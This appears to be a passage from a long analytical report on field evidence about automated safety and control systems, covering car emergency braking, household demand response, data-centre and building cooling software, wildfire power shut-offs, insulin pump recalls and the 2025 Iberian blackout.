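The comparison still isn't randomised. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy a car with safety equipment. They hit fewer vehicles, but other drivers hit them about as often as they hit anyone else, so some of the effect attributed to the brakes could come from their caution. The study recorded whether each car was built with automatic braking, not whether the system was switched on, so it measures the effect of fitting the system, including in cars whose drivers had turned it off. The 49 per cent is the combined effect of automatic braking and a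 collision warning, because every car with the brakes also had the warning, and some drivers will have braked by themselves when it sounded.

The method is also poorly suited to detecting harm from false braking. If a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, the study counts the crash in the comparison group, which represents ordinary exposure. Suppose automatic braking cuts crashes into the vehicle in front from 100 to 54, but needless braking raises the number of times cars are struck from 100 to 105. The study would compare 54 with 105 and report a reduction of nearly 49 per cent instead of 46, so the harm would make the system look slightly better. PARTS cites research using actual mileage that supports its choice of comparison crashes, so any such error is probably small, but evidence on false braking must come from other sources.

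### False braking

Most of that evidence comes from drivers' complaints. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in an American trucking magazine, describes an investigation that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened in May 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks. Drivers had made 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane. In late 2026 the agency was still investigating and had not published a final conclusion. Truckers have also told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend can set off the brakes. In 2022, NHTSA opened investigations into similar complaints about Tesla and Honda cars.

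Trucks may be harder to brake automatically than cars. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told a congressional committee in 2024 that a tanker full of moving liquid has to stop differently from a trailer full of paper towels. A braking rule that assumes one stopping distance will be wrong for many loads.

Eighteen complaints cannot show how often cars brake needlessly, and a hypothetical example shows why that rate matters. Suppose 100,000 cars drive a billion miles in a year and, without automatic braking, would run into the vehicle in front 400 times. Automatic braking prevents 200 of these crashes. If each car also brakes needlessly once every 100,000 miles, or about once in ten years for an average driver, there will be 10,000 false alarms, and precision will be about 4 per cent. The system is still worth having if hardly any false alarms do harm. But if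 one in a hundred causes a crash from behind, that adds 100 crashes and cancels half the benefit. Most drivers would never have experienced a dangerous false alarm, so surveys of their satisfaction would not reveal the problem.

Carmakers could measure the rate of unneeded braking directly, because a car can record when it braked by itself and what its sensors detected. The harm an unneeded stop can do depends on the surroundings. A car that brakes suddenly may be hit by another car a few metres behind it, a risk that a train halting for a mistaken earthquake warning does not face.

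### The American braking standard in late 2026

Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking to almost all their American vehicles, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95 per cent. The promise did not guarantee how well the systems would work. In May 2024, NHTSA issued a performance standard, FMVSS 127, for new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its main requirements. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle and up to 45 for a pedestrian, although it doesn't have to avoid the collision at those speeds. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that the standard also includes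 tests to limit false activations.

NHTSA predicted that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters story on Boursorama, reports that the agency estimated the cost at $354 million a year. These figures are projections, not results from cars that meet the standard.

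Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 it clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but kept the main requirements (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It argues that available technology can hardly meet the standard, especially the requirement to avoid contact at 62 miles an hour, and that cars built to meet it would brake erratically and confuse their drivers. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule.

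On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its deadline for automatic emergency braking in new cars by two years. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models had found problems at high speed and in low light. The deadline would move from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* adds that the proposal would clarify how much test speeds may vary and set procedures for checking that a car can detect a fault in its own braking system. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the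 road.

The test results support the carmakers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but they don't show that meeting it would cause erratic braking. They can also be read as a reason for the standard, since existing systems most need to improve at high speeds and in the dark. The two-year extension is only a proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes it as done. The 2029 deadline still applies unless the agency adopts the proposal as a final rule.

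## Field studies of automated control of electricity supply and demand

Automated control of household electricity is easier to test in randomised trials than automated traffic signals or car brakes, because a utility can switch off the same water heater on some days and not on others. Most of the evidence on automated systems for wildfire protection and grid control rooms still comes from the companies that run the systems.

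The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. Most large generators turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the supply, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers use more than the stations produce, the extra energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down. Power stations correct small drops in frequency within seconds. In a large drop, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse, and relays begin to cut off districts. Relays did this in the Iberian blackout of April 2025 but failed to prevent the collapse. With a good forecast, operators can arrange more supply or less demand hours earlier, but on some days demand exceeds every forecast. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki (2025) puts the winter peak in Texas at 57 gigawatts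 in a typical year and 67 in an extreme one. In the record cold of 15 February 2021, the peak reached 69 gigawatts.

### Air conditioners, heaters and car chargers

A thermostat can reduce peak demand by *pre-cooling*. It cools the house more than usual while electricity is plentiful, then lets the temperature rise during the peak. If a household normally keeps its home at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat might cool it to 70 in the morning and not cool it again until it reaches 75. The walls and furniture warm up slowly, so the compressor may stay off for hours.

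Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, tested such a feature in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity in the afternoon. In August 2019 the thermostat maker Ecobee invited a randomly chosen group of customers to switch the feature on, and the researchers compared 1,319 invited households with 814 others. Because the invitations were random, the researchers could estimate the feature's effect on the households that used it, even though some people ignored the invitation. For example, if 30 per cent of households use a feature because they were invited, and average compressor time across all invited households falls by 12 minutes, the feature must have saved an average of about 40 minutes in each home that used it.

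The Ontario feature cut compressor time between 11 am and 5 pm by about 44 minutes, or 88 per cent. On average, homes were 0.20 to 0.25 degrees further from their occupants' preferred temperature. About two-thirds of households had no extra discomfort, and it was concentrated in homes where people were usually in during the day. People occasionally overrode the thermostat, which cancelled that day's saving, but they rarely turned the feature off permanently.

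The saving was large as a percentage but small in absolute terms, because compressors would otherwise have run for only about 50 minutes in those six hours. Households saved 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. Blonz and colleagues estimate that giving away 100,000 such thermostats would lower Ontario's demand by 8 to 11 megawatts between 4 and 5 pm on an average summer day, or roughly 100 watts per thermostat, allowing for owners who would never switch the feature on. Ontario's prices follow a published timetable, so the feature is closer to a timer than to a system that predicts a shortage.

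Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, measured the effect of having the utility act instead of the householder. A Canadian utility randomly divided eligible customers into groups and invited most of them to join a programme. Over 17 months, each household that joined one of the three programmes below had three or four "peak events" a month, in which it earned a few dollars by using less electricity for three hours. The researchers drew a separate random schedule for each household, and the utility gave notice 21 hours and 2 hours before each event.

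| Programme | Who cut consumption | Joined when invited | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The utility, by remote control of heaters, water tanks or car chargers | 42% | 26.3% |
| Tech | The household, using the same equipment through an app | 48% | 4.8% |
| Manual | The household, by hand | 59% | 5.3% |

The app alone made no detectable difference, even though households could switch off a water heater by pressing a button. Doubling the reward for halving consumption, from 3 to 6 Canadian dollars, also made no detectable difference. Households in the central programme could cancel the switch-off for any device but did so only 4 per cent of the time, mostly for thermostats.

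Fewer people accepted the central programme, but it saved the most. Multiplying the share who joined by the average reduction gives about 11 per cent per invited household, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for the other programmes. This comparison is rough, and in Bailey and colleagues' own checks central control sometimes saved closer to two or three times as much as the other programmes, rather than five. The participants had already downloaded the utility's app, so they may have been more interested in electricity than most customers. The paper had not been peer-reviewed, and the utility partly funded the study.

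Because the events came at random times, the trial measured the effect of the action but did not test a forecast. A utility would normally choose the coldest evenings, when heaters use more power and there is more to save.

NRECA's *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), a report from the association of American rural electric cooperatives, describes a thermostat pilot that cut demand by 0.94 kilowatts per home in summer events and 1.9 in winter ones. Participants opted out of 13 per cent of summer events and 6 per cent of winter ones. Users TCP's *Improving uptake of smart thermostats (CA)* (2024) reports that an Ontario trial produced strong reductions in Stouffville and Armitage but weaker, less regular ones in Muskoka, perhaps because homes there differ in construction and occupancy. Consumption on other days hardly changed, so the thermostats had not led people to use less electricity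 generally. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues tested thermostats in California that responded to changing prices, and examined rejected control signals as well as opt-outs. A utility that counts only opt-outs misses these rejections and will overestimate how many homes respond.

### The rebound after an event

In the Canadian trial, consumption jumped as soon as each event ended, because water tanks and rooms had to heat up again and cars resumed charging. Bailey and colleagues call this "snap-back". A utility that switches everything back on at once can create a new peak.

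Suppose a utility switches off heaters in 10,000 homes from 5 to 8 pm and saves half a kilowatt in each, or 5 megawatts in total. For the first hour afterwards, each home uses 1 kilowatt more than usual, which adds 10 megawatts. If demand at 8 pm would normally have been 4 megawatts below the earlier peak, it is now 6 megawatts above that peak.

The utility could instead release 2,500 homes at 8 pm and another 2,500 each hour after that. Between 8 and 9, the first group would add 2.5 megawatts while the other three still saved 3.75, so demand would be below normal. But the last group would wait until 11 pm, and its homes would be colder by then. Bailey and colleagues also suggest turning devices down rather than off. Both methods spread the rebound over a longer period but do not remove it.

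### The Colorado lockout of August 2022

Most thermostat programmes let customers override an event, but on 30 August 2022 Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado for hours. Xcel had declared an energy emergency after temperatures passed 90 degrees Fahrenheit (32 Celsius), with air conditioners running hard and an unexpected outage in Pueblo. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the thermostat in one house stayed at 78 or 79 degrees Fahrenheit, and that some customers said their homes had reached 88 degrees (31 Celsius).

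The customers had all joined AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. It allowed overrides except in an energy emergency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022). Xcel said it had not blocked overrides in the programme's first six years (Colorado Politics, *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency*, 2022). Tony Talarico, who tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's house, told Denver7 that he had no idea a lockout was possible. An Xcel vice president replied that customers had chosen to join, and that the event was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful.

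By a rough calculation, 22,000 homes would have saved about 21 megawatts if each saved as much as in the cooperatives' summer pilot. At the pilot's opt-out rate of 13 per cent, the lock would have added only about 3 megawatts to what an ordinary event would have achieved. More people would probably have opted out on such a hot day, so the true figure could be much higher. But an ordinary event would still have achieved most of the reduction, and Xcel could have tried one first if there was time.

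The lock also removed households' only way to tell the system that something was wrong. A few hours at 88 degrees is unpleasant for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone who is old or ill, and the utility cannot infer from a thermostat reading who is in the house. An exemption for customers who declare a medical need would have had little downside if only a small share of customers used it.

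Xcel had an interest in limiting overrides even before the lockout. When South Dakota's regulator asked why customers should receive a rebate if they could opt out, Xcel Energy replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it tracked opt-outs and could change the participation of customers who abused them. Yet in August 2026, an enrolment page for AC Rewards on GreaterGrid still included the promise that customers could "opt out of any event, any time". Customers are likely to remember that promise rather than any exception in the full terms.

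### Dimming heat pumps and chargers in Germany

Since January 2024, Germany has required new heat pumps, private car chargers, cooling systems and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts to be remotely controllable by the local network operator as a condition of connection, according to Ohra Energie's customer information, *Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen*. The rule implements section 14a of the country's energy law. The German energy agency, dena (2024), explains that the country cannot wait for stronger local cables before it connects large numbers of heat pumps and chargers.

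An operator may reduce the power a device draws from the grid, but cannot switch it off. Suppose a street has a transformer that can carry 250 kilowatts. One evening the homes use 60 kilowatts for everything except cars, and 20 cars start charging at 11 kilowatts each. The total of 280 kilowatts would overload the transformer. If the operator limits each charger to 4.2 kilowatts, the total falls to 144 kilowatts. A driver who needs 10 kilowatt-hours then waits almost two and a half hours instead of 55 minutes, which hardly matters overnight but could matter before an evening trip.

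VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, describes the power to intervene as temporary and strictly local. Only the operator of the local network may use it, and only when that network is in a critical state. This makes it narrower than a thermostat programme that a utility can use to save money across a whole region.

The draft rule included fixed restrictions as a temporary solution and a long-term plan for "curative" control, which responds to an overload in the network. Curative control acts later than control based on a forecast, which avoids needless dimming but leaves less time to respond if a message fails to arrive. During the consultation, an expert paper for the consumer federation vzbv (2022) welcomed the main features of the long-term plan but objected that the draft did not limit how long an operator could restrict a device each day. Without a limit, an operator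 could use dimming as a cheap substitute for new cables, and households on the same streets would be inconvenienced every winter.

Germany has had little time to learn how well this works. A control box has to pass the operator's signal to the device, and in its *FAQ § 14a EnWG* (2024), Stadtwerke Bamberg expected the boxes to become available only in 2026. Some customers' compensation, a reduction in network charges, has also been late. In *Rundschreiben 4 2026* (2026), the federal regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, threatened two network operators with penalties for failing to introduce the required reductions properly and gave them until 30 September 2026 to do so. A useful evaluation would record how often and for how long operators reduced the power to devices on each street, and whether an overload was really developing.

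### Software that runs the cooling

Large buildings and data centres use a lot of electricity for cooling. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced software that recommended cooling settings to staff in Google's data centres. By 2018, the software controlled the cooling directly, within limits set by the operators, who could take back control.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the best published test of this approach outside Google's data centres. Researchers from DeepMind, Google and the building equipment company Trane tested it on the chilled-water plant of a university campus and that of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

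Every five minutes, the software takes in 50 measurements, such as temperatures and water flows, and compares up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. It considers only combinations that satisfy 59 limits on the settings. A group of neural networks then predicts energy use and 24 other quantities that must stay within limits. The networks have the same design but different training, so disagreement between them indicates uncertainty, and the software adds a margin to allow for it. For example, if a water temperature must not exceed 55 degrees and the networks predict 54 with a spread of 1.5, a margin equal to the spread brings the forecast to 55.5, and the software rejects that combination. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes tries a more uncertain one to learn from the result. The building's own control system makes further safety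 checks and can change the settings before they reach the equipment.

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues ran the software and Trane's existing rule-based controller on alternate days for three months at each site. They discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The software used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand, so the savings over a typical building's rules might be larger. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on temperatures and other conditions, at similar rates.

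The software saved less in hot weather and when buildings needed a lot of cooling, because the equipment was running near its maximum and left the software fewer choices. The grid is also likely to be short of power at those times, so the 13 per cent saving over three months cannot be assumed to apply on the summer afternoon when demand is highest. The tests took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so they provide little evidence about extreme heat.

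Luo and colleagues also found that a network could predict energy use accurately and still be useless for choosing settings. The old controller had rarely varied some of its settings, so a network trained on its records could predict well from the weather and demand while ignoring the settings. The engineers detected the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and checking whether the prediction changed as physics would suggest. They then redesigned the networks and trained them on the more varied data from the days when the software was in control.

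*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats these two experiments as the main case for the method in commercial cooling, but notes that they are not a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public technical source. Luo and colleagues describe the data centre algorithm as similar to theirs, which is some support, but this is a brief statement from the companies involved, not an independent test.

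### Cutting power to prevent wildfires

In dry, windy weather, a power line can start a fire if a branch touches it or the wind brings it down. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, reduces this risk in two ways. In a planned shut-off, staff use weather forecasts to decide which lines to turn off, and they usually warn customers first. The other method is a fast-trip setting on the line's protective equipment, which turns off the power within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault (PG&E's *Wildfire Safety Outages*). This happens automatically, based on fixed electrical limits, without anyone's approval.

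Fast-trip settings on power lines are almost the reverse of the change cardiologists made to defibrillators. Ordinary line protection often allows a brief fault to clear by itself, for example when a twig brushes a wire and falls. A fast-trip setting cuts the power sooner, which causes more needless outages but reduces the energy available to start a fire. Crews also have to patrol the line before restoring power, so a fault lasting less than a second can leave homes without electricity for hours.

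An invented example shows why a utility might use the setting only in dangerous conditions. Suppose each outage costs customers and the utility $50,000, and one fault in 1,000 would start a fire without the setting. On a damp day, one fire in 200 becomes a disaster costing $5 billion, so the average loss per fault is $25,000 and cutting the power costs more than it saves. On a dry, windy day, one fire in 20 becomes a disaster and the average loss rises to $250,000. The setting is then worthwhile even if it prevents only 65 per cent of fires, although 999 of every 1,000 outages would follow faults that would not have started a fire.

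PG&E's fast-trip settings protect 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers. PG&E says that in 2024 there were 65 per cent fewer reportable ignitions on these lines in high-risk districts than in an average year from 2018 to 2020. According to a footnote in PG&E (2025), a customer fact sheet, the evaluation covered conditions in which a destructive fire was more likely. That should remove some of the effect of a mild year, but it is still a before-and-after comparison by the company. PG&E was also burying lines, fitting covered wires and cutting back trees, which would have prevented some fires without the settings. The years before the programme included some of California's worst fires, so some improvement was likely anyway.

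Randomly leaving PG&E's more sensitive settings off in dangerous weather would be hard to defend. But if the utility switches them on when a fire-danger score passes a fixed level, researchers could compare days just above that level with days just below it. They could also count extra outages, which ignition figures leave out. PG&E acknowledges that the settings can cause outages.

Inspections provide some evidence of what would have happened without a planned shut-off. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2025) covers a shut-off on 19 to 22 June 2025 and includes a section on damage and hazards to overhead lines. A branch lying across a dead wire suggests that the shut-off may have prevented a fire. This is better evidence than the absence of fires, but it is not proof, since most such faults would not have started one.

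An outage can be life-threatening for someone who relies on a ventilator, an oxygen machine or refrigerated medicine. Planned shut-offs give these people time to charge batteries or leave, but a fast-trip outage comes without warning, so they have to be prepared throughout the fire season. In 2022, PG&E offered generator rebates and portable batteries to customers in its Medical Baseline programme, which is for people who need electricity for medical reasons. To qualify for a battery, a customer had to live in a high-risk area or have had at least two planned shut-offs since 2020. The company dropped an earlier requirement that recipients have a low income.

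A portable battery may not last long enough. An oxygen machine drawing 300 watts would empty a one-kilowatt-hour battery in just over three hours. Xcel in Colorado now offers eligible medical customers up to $10,000 towards a home battery, and CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* describes its purpose as giving people time to charge devices, make a plan and get to safety. These programmes reduce the harm that early shut-offs do to the people who enrol. They do not measure how many people have become ill or died during shut-offs, and a utility's medical list will miss anyone who never applied. A fair assessment of shut-offs would count those illnesses and deaths as well as the fires avoided.

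### Advice in grid control rooms

Grid control is already highly automated. Frequency controllers adjust power stations every few seconds, and protective relays disconnect damaged equipment faster than a person could react. These systems mostly use formulas and fixed limits. Grid operators have so far used learned models mainly to forecast demand, wind and solar output, and to help staff decide what to do.

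ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that could give its operators "real-time insights and recommendations", with the operators still making the decisions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, has also published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, that paper links interest in the technology to the growing complexity of the power system. In North American control rooms, NERC-certified staff make the decisions about switching and load.

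One attraction of AI in control rooms is that it could help operators deal with too much information. Kroposki notes that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms. He presents generative AI as a possible next step for control rooms, and points out that the industry has used other forms of AI for decades. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 that considered how machine learning might help operators with data overload and mental strain. A program that groups 200 alarms from one storm under a single cause could be useful even if it doesn't control any equipment. But it could also hide the one alarm that had a different cause, much as a hospital warning can distract staff from another illness.

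A system that only gives advice can still have large effects. If it forecasts the next day's demand 2 gigawatts too low, staff may start too few power stations and, by the afternoon, may not have time to start more. An operator who accepts nearly every recommendation adds little protection against such an error, despite being formally in charge. The risk is greatest in conditions that are rare in the model's training data, such as the 2021 cold in Texas.

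Demand response can also distort the forecasts that trigger it. A model retrained on days when the utility cut demand may underestimate later peaks, much as a retrained hospital model can underestimate patients' risk. Forecasters can add the estimated reduction back to the recorded demand before retraining, but only if the estimate is reliable. One reason to keep leaving some randomly chosen homes out of demand response events is that they help forecasters estimate the reduction reliably.

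White papers explain why operators want learned models but do not show that the models improve decisions. An operator could run a new tool for a season without showing staff its output, to check its forecasts, then show its advice to staff on randomly chosen shifts, as researchers did with sepsis alerts in a Thai emergency department. Blackouts are too rare to serve as the main outcome, but the operator could compare shifts with and without the advice on the time staff take to find a fault, the cost of reserve power and the number of operating limits exceeded.

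## What recalls and accident investigations show

Much of the evidence on fatal pump failures and national blackouts comes from recalls and accident investigations, because these events are too rare for most trials to measure. These records can show how a failure happened but not how often such failures happen, because calculating a rate also requires knowing, for example, how many devices are in use and how long people have used them.

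Recall notices often report injuries without saying how many devices were affected. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* gives both figures for a software fault in the Mobi, an insulin pump from Tandem Diabetes Care, the American company behind Control-IQ. The recall affected more than 17,700 pumps, and Tandem had received four reports of serious injury by early November 2025. That is about one report for every 4,400 pumps, but it is only a rough guide to the risk because some people had probably worn the pump for much longer than others, Tandem may not have heard about some injuries, and some of the reported injuries may have had another cause.

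The number of devices in a recall is a poor measure of how dangerous the defect is. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, puts a recall in Class I if there is a reasonable chance of serious injury or death, and in Class II if serious harm is unlikely. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists a Class I recall of 85 Tandem Mobi insulin pumps. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists a Class II recall of 122,958 Tandem pumps.

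### Glucose sensors that read too low

In late 2025 the FDA warned that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors were reading too low. By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem (FDA, 2025). The American Hospital Association's notice of the later Class I recall, *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors*, lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "since Jan. 7". This almost certainly means up to 7 January 2026, because Abbott had already reported the seven deaths in November.

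The FDA attributes the danger to users' decisions. Someone who sees a false low may eat carbohydrates they don't need, or skip or delay an insulin dose, and their glucose then rises further. The FDA's alert does not mention automated pumps. Some pumps can use the Libre 3 Plus, and *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), on Recall Atlas, lists a recall of a Tandem phone app that failed to pair with it. But the published counts do not separate people who chose their own doses from people whose pump set the dose. The seven deaths are therefore evidence of the harm false readings can do, but cannot be counted as deaths from automated insulin delivery.

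A closed-loop pump would respond to the same error by keeping the wearer's glucose too high. If the sensor always read 60 too low and the pump's target were 110, the pump would adjust the insulin until the sensor read 110, when the wearer's glucose was actually 170. The pump's records would show excellent control. If the sensor instead stuck at 65, the pump would withhold insulin for as long as that reading lasted, however high the wearer's glucose went.

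Pumps are particularly vulnerable to this kind of error because their designers, who rightly treat lows as more dangerous than highs, make them react strongly to low readings, whether or not those readings are correct. A finger-prick blood test would reveal the mistake, but a wearer who feels well and sees a normal reading has little reason to do one.

### Pumps that stopped for faults they did not have

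An insulin pump also monitors itself, and should stop and sound an alarm if the tube to the body becomes blocked. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps did so when nothing was blocking the tube. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report based on the regulator's notice, reports that insulin then stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the false alarms. The company is removing certain pumps from use and has sent new instructions to owners of the others.

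Stopping the pump makes sense if the blockage is real, because little or no insulin is reaching the body anyway, and continuing to pump builds up pressure that can push an unplanned dose through when the blockage clears. But if the tube is clear, stopping cuts off a working supply. Nearly all the harm from stopping therefore comes from false alarms, so the pump's designers need to know how common those are to judge whether the rule is good.

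The four injuries mentioned earlier came from a different self-check. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025), the Mobi's software monitors the electric current in the motor that vibrates the pump to alert its wearer. Some versions of the software wrongly detected a fault in this motor. The pump then displayed "Malfunction 12", stopped delivering insulin and stopped communicating with the glucose sensor and the phone app. The wearer lost both the insulin and the readings that would have shown glucose rising, although the suspected fault was not in the mechanism that delivers insulin.

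Tandem's older t:slim X2 pump has responded in the same way to a real fault. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice describes faulty speaker wiring that can make the pump malfunction and stop delivering insulin. HCAM's *FDA Alert*, a notice to American care homes, lists 59 reported injuries and no deaths. Stopping has some logic, since the wearer of a pump that cannot sound an alarm may not notice a later failure. However, it cuts off insulin immediately to guard against an interruption that might never happen. The Mobi could give audible alerts as well as vibrate, so it could have kept delivering insulin while signalling that it needed replacing.

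A pump with predictive suspension restarts by itself once glucose is rising. After a false blockage alarm, however, delivery resumes only when someone responds, so a wearer who sleeps through the alarm may go without insulin until morning.

### A false trend across missing readings

Control-IQ+, a newer version of Tandem's dosing software, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin to match, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World's First and Only Tubeless AID*. When the sensor loses contact with the pump, the software has to fill in the missing readings before it can calculate a trend. In version 7.9 of the pump software, it filled them in incorrectly if glucose was above 255 milligrams per decilitre at the start or end of the gap. According to the FDA's record, the pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin.

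An invented example shows how a wrong trend can lead to a wrong dose even when the sensor's readings are correct. A man's glucose is 270 at 10:00, when his sensor loses contact, and 230 at 10:30, when it reconnects. A straight line between these readings falls by 1.3 a minute, so the forecast for 11:00 is 190. If the software wrongly starts the line at 200, glucose appears to be rising by 1 a minute and the forecast is 260. The pump then gives extra insulin to a man whose glucose is falling.

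The FDA's only stated cause is a change in the software's design. The number 255 may be a clue, since it is the largest value that fits in a single byte of computer memory, and anything larger would be stored incorrectly. That is speculation, but it would explain why the defect appeared only at high glucose.

Tandem told customers to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately but keep using the pump, which would then deliver insulin at the rates they had programmed. This is a much better fallback than stopping the pump, because the wearer still gets background insulin. Without the automatic corrections, the wearer has to watch for high and low blood sugar, as people with ordinary pumps do.

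Problems continued after version 7.9. The Class II recall of August 2025 concerned another Control-IQ+ defect, which affected versions including 7.9.0.1 when the pump was paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. In October, Tandem told Mobi users to install version 7.9.0.2 to correct the false motor fault. Remote updates let a manufacturer repair thousands of pumps without collecting them, but can spread a new mistake just as quickly. A company could limit the damage by first sending each update to a small, randomly chosen group of users and comparing their alarms and glucose levels with everyone else's.

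### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the outage affected nearly 60 million people. Portugal had power again at 0:22 the next morning and Spain at 4:00, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

In the blackout of 28 April 2025, voltage rose too fast for the available controls, and power stations disconnected to prevent damage. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by two people from countries the blackout did not affect, investigated the causes. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the panel's final report in March 2026. The report's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), concludes that many factors interacted and that no earlier European blackout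 had been of this kind.

Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A long high-voltage line produces an amount that depends on its voltage and absorbs an amount that rises with the square of the current. Suppose a heavily loaded line produces 60 megavars, the unit of reactive power, and absorbs 80, for a net absorption of 20. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, or 20, and becomes a net producer of 40. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends towards high voltage.

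The account of the main events comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a media briefing by the panel. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) gives the times of the oscillations, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, gives the time of the full blackout.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:07 | Power and frequency oscillate 0.63 times a second |
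| 12:19 to 12:21 | A second oscillation, 0.2 times a second |
| 12:32:57 | Generation of 355 megawatts disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
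| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

Spanish operators responded to the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting 11 more transmission lines in Spain, as they had agreed beforehand with their French counterparts. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because the lines were more lightly loaded and the extra lines produced reactive power of their own. The voltage stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had at times been low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to reconnect the rest by hand.

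Most of the large renewable plants did not help control the voltage, because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. In the 48 seconds after 12:32, their output fell by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a plant with a typical setting absorbs about 0.2 megavars for each megawatt it produces, so this drop removed roughly 100 megavars of absorption when the grid needed more.

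The first large disconnection, in Granada, removed another 165 megavars of absorption. The voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kilovolts, well under Spain's limit of 435. But a plant's relay may measure voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the main grid is within limits. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the others. The three disconnections in the table total 2,010 megawatts, about 8 per cent of Spain's demand at the time.

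### Why load shedding did not help

Carbon Brief reports that the grid frequency in Iberia dropped to 48 cycles a second and automatic load shedding began. Relays disconnected large pumps as well as ordinary customers.

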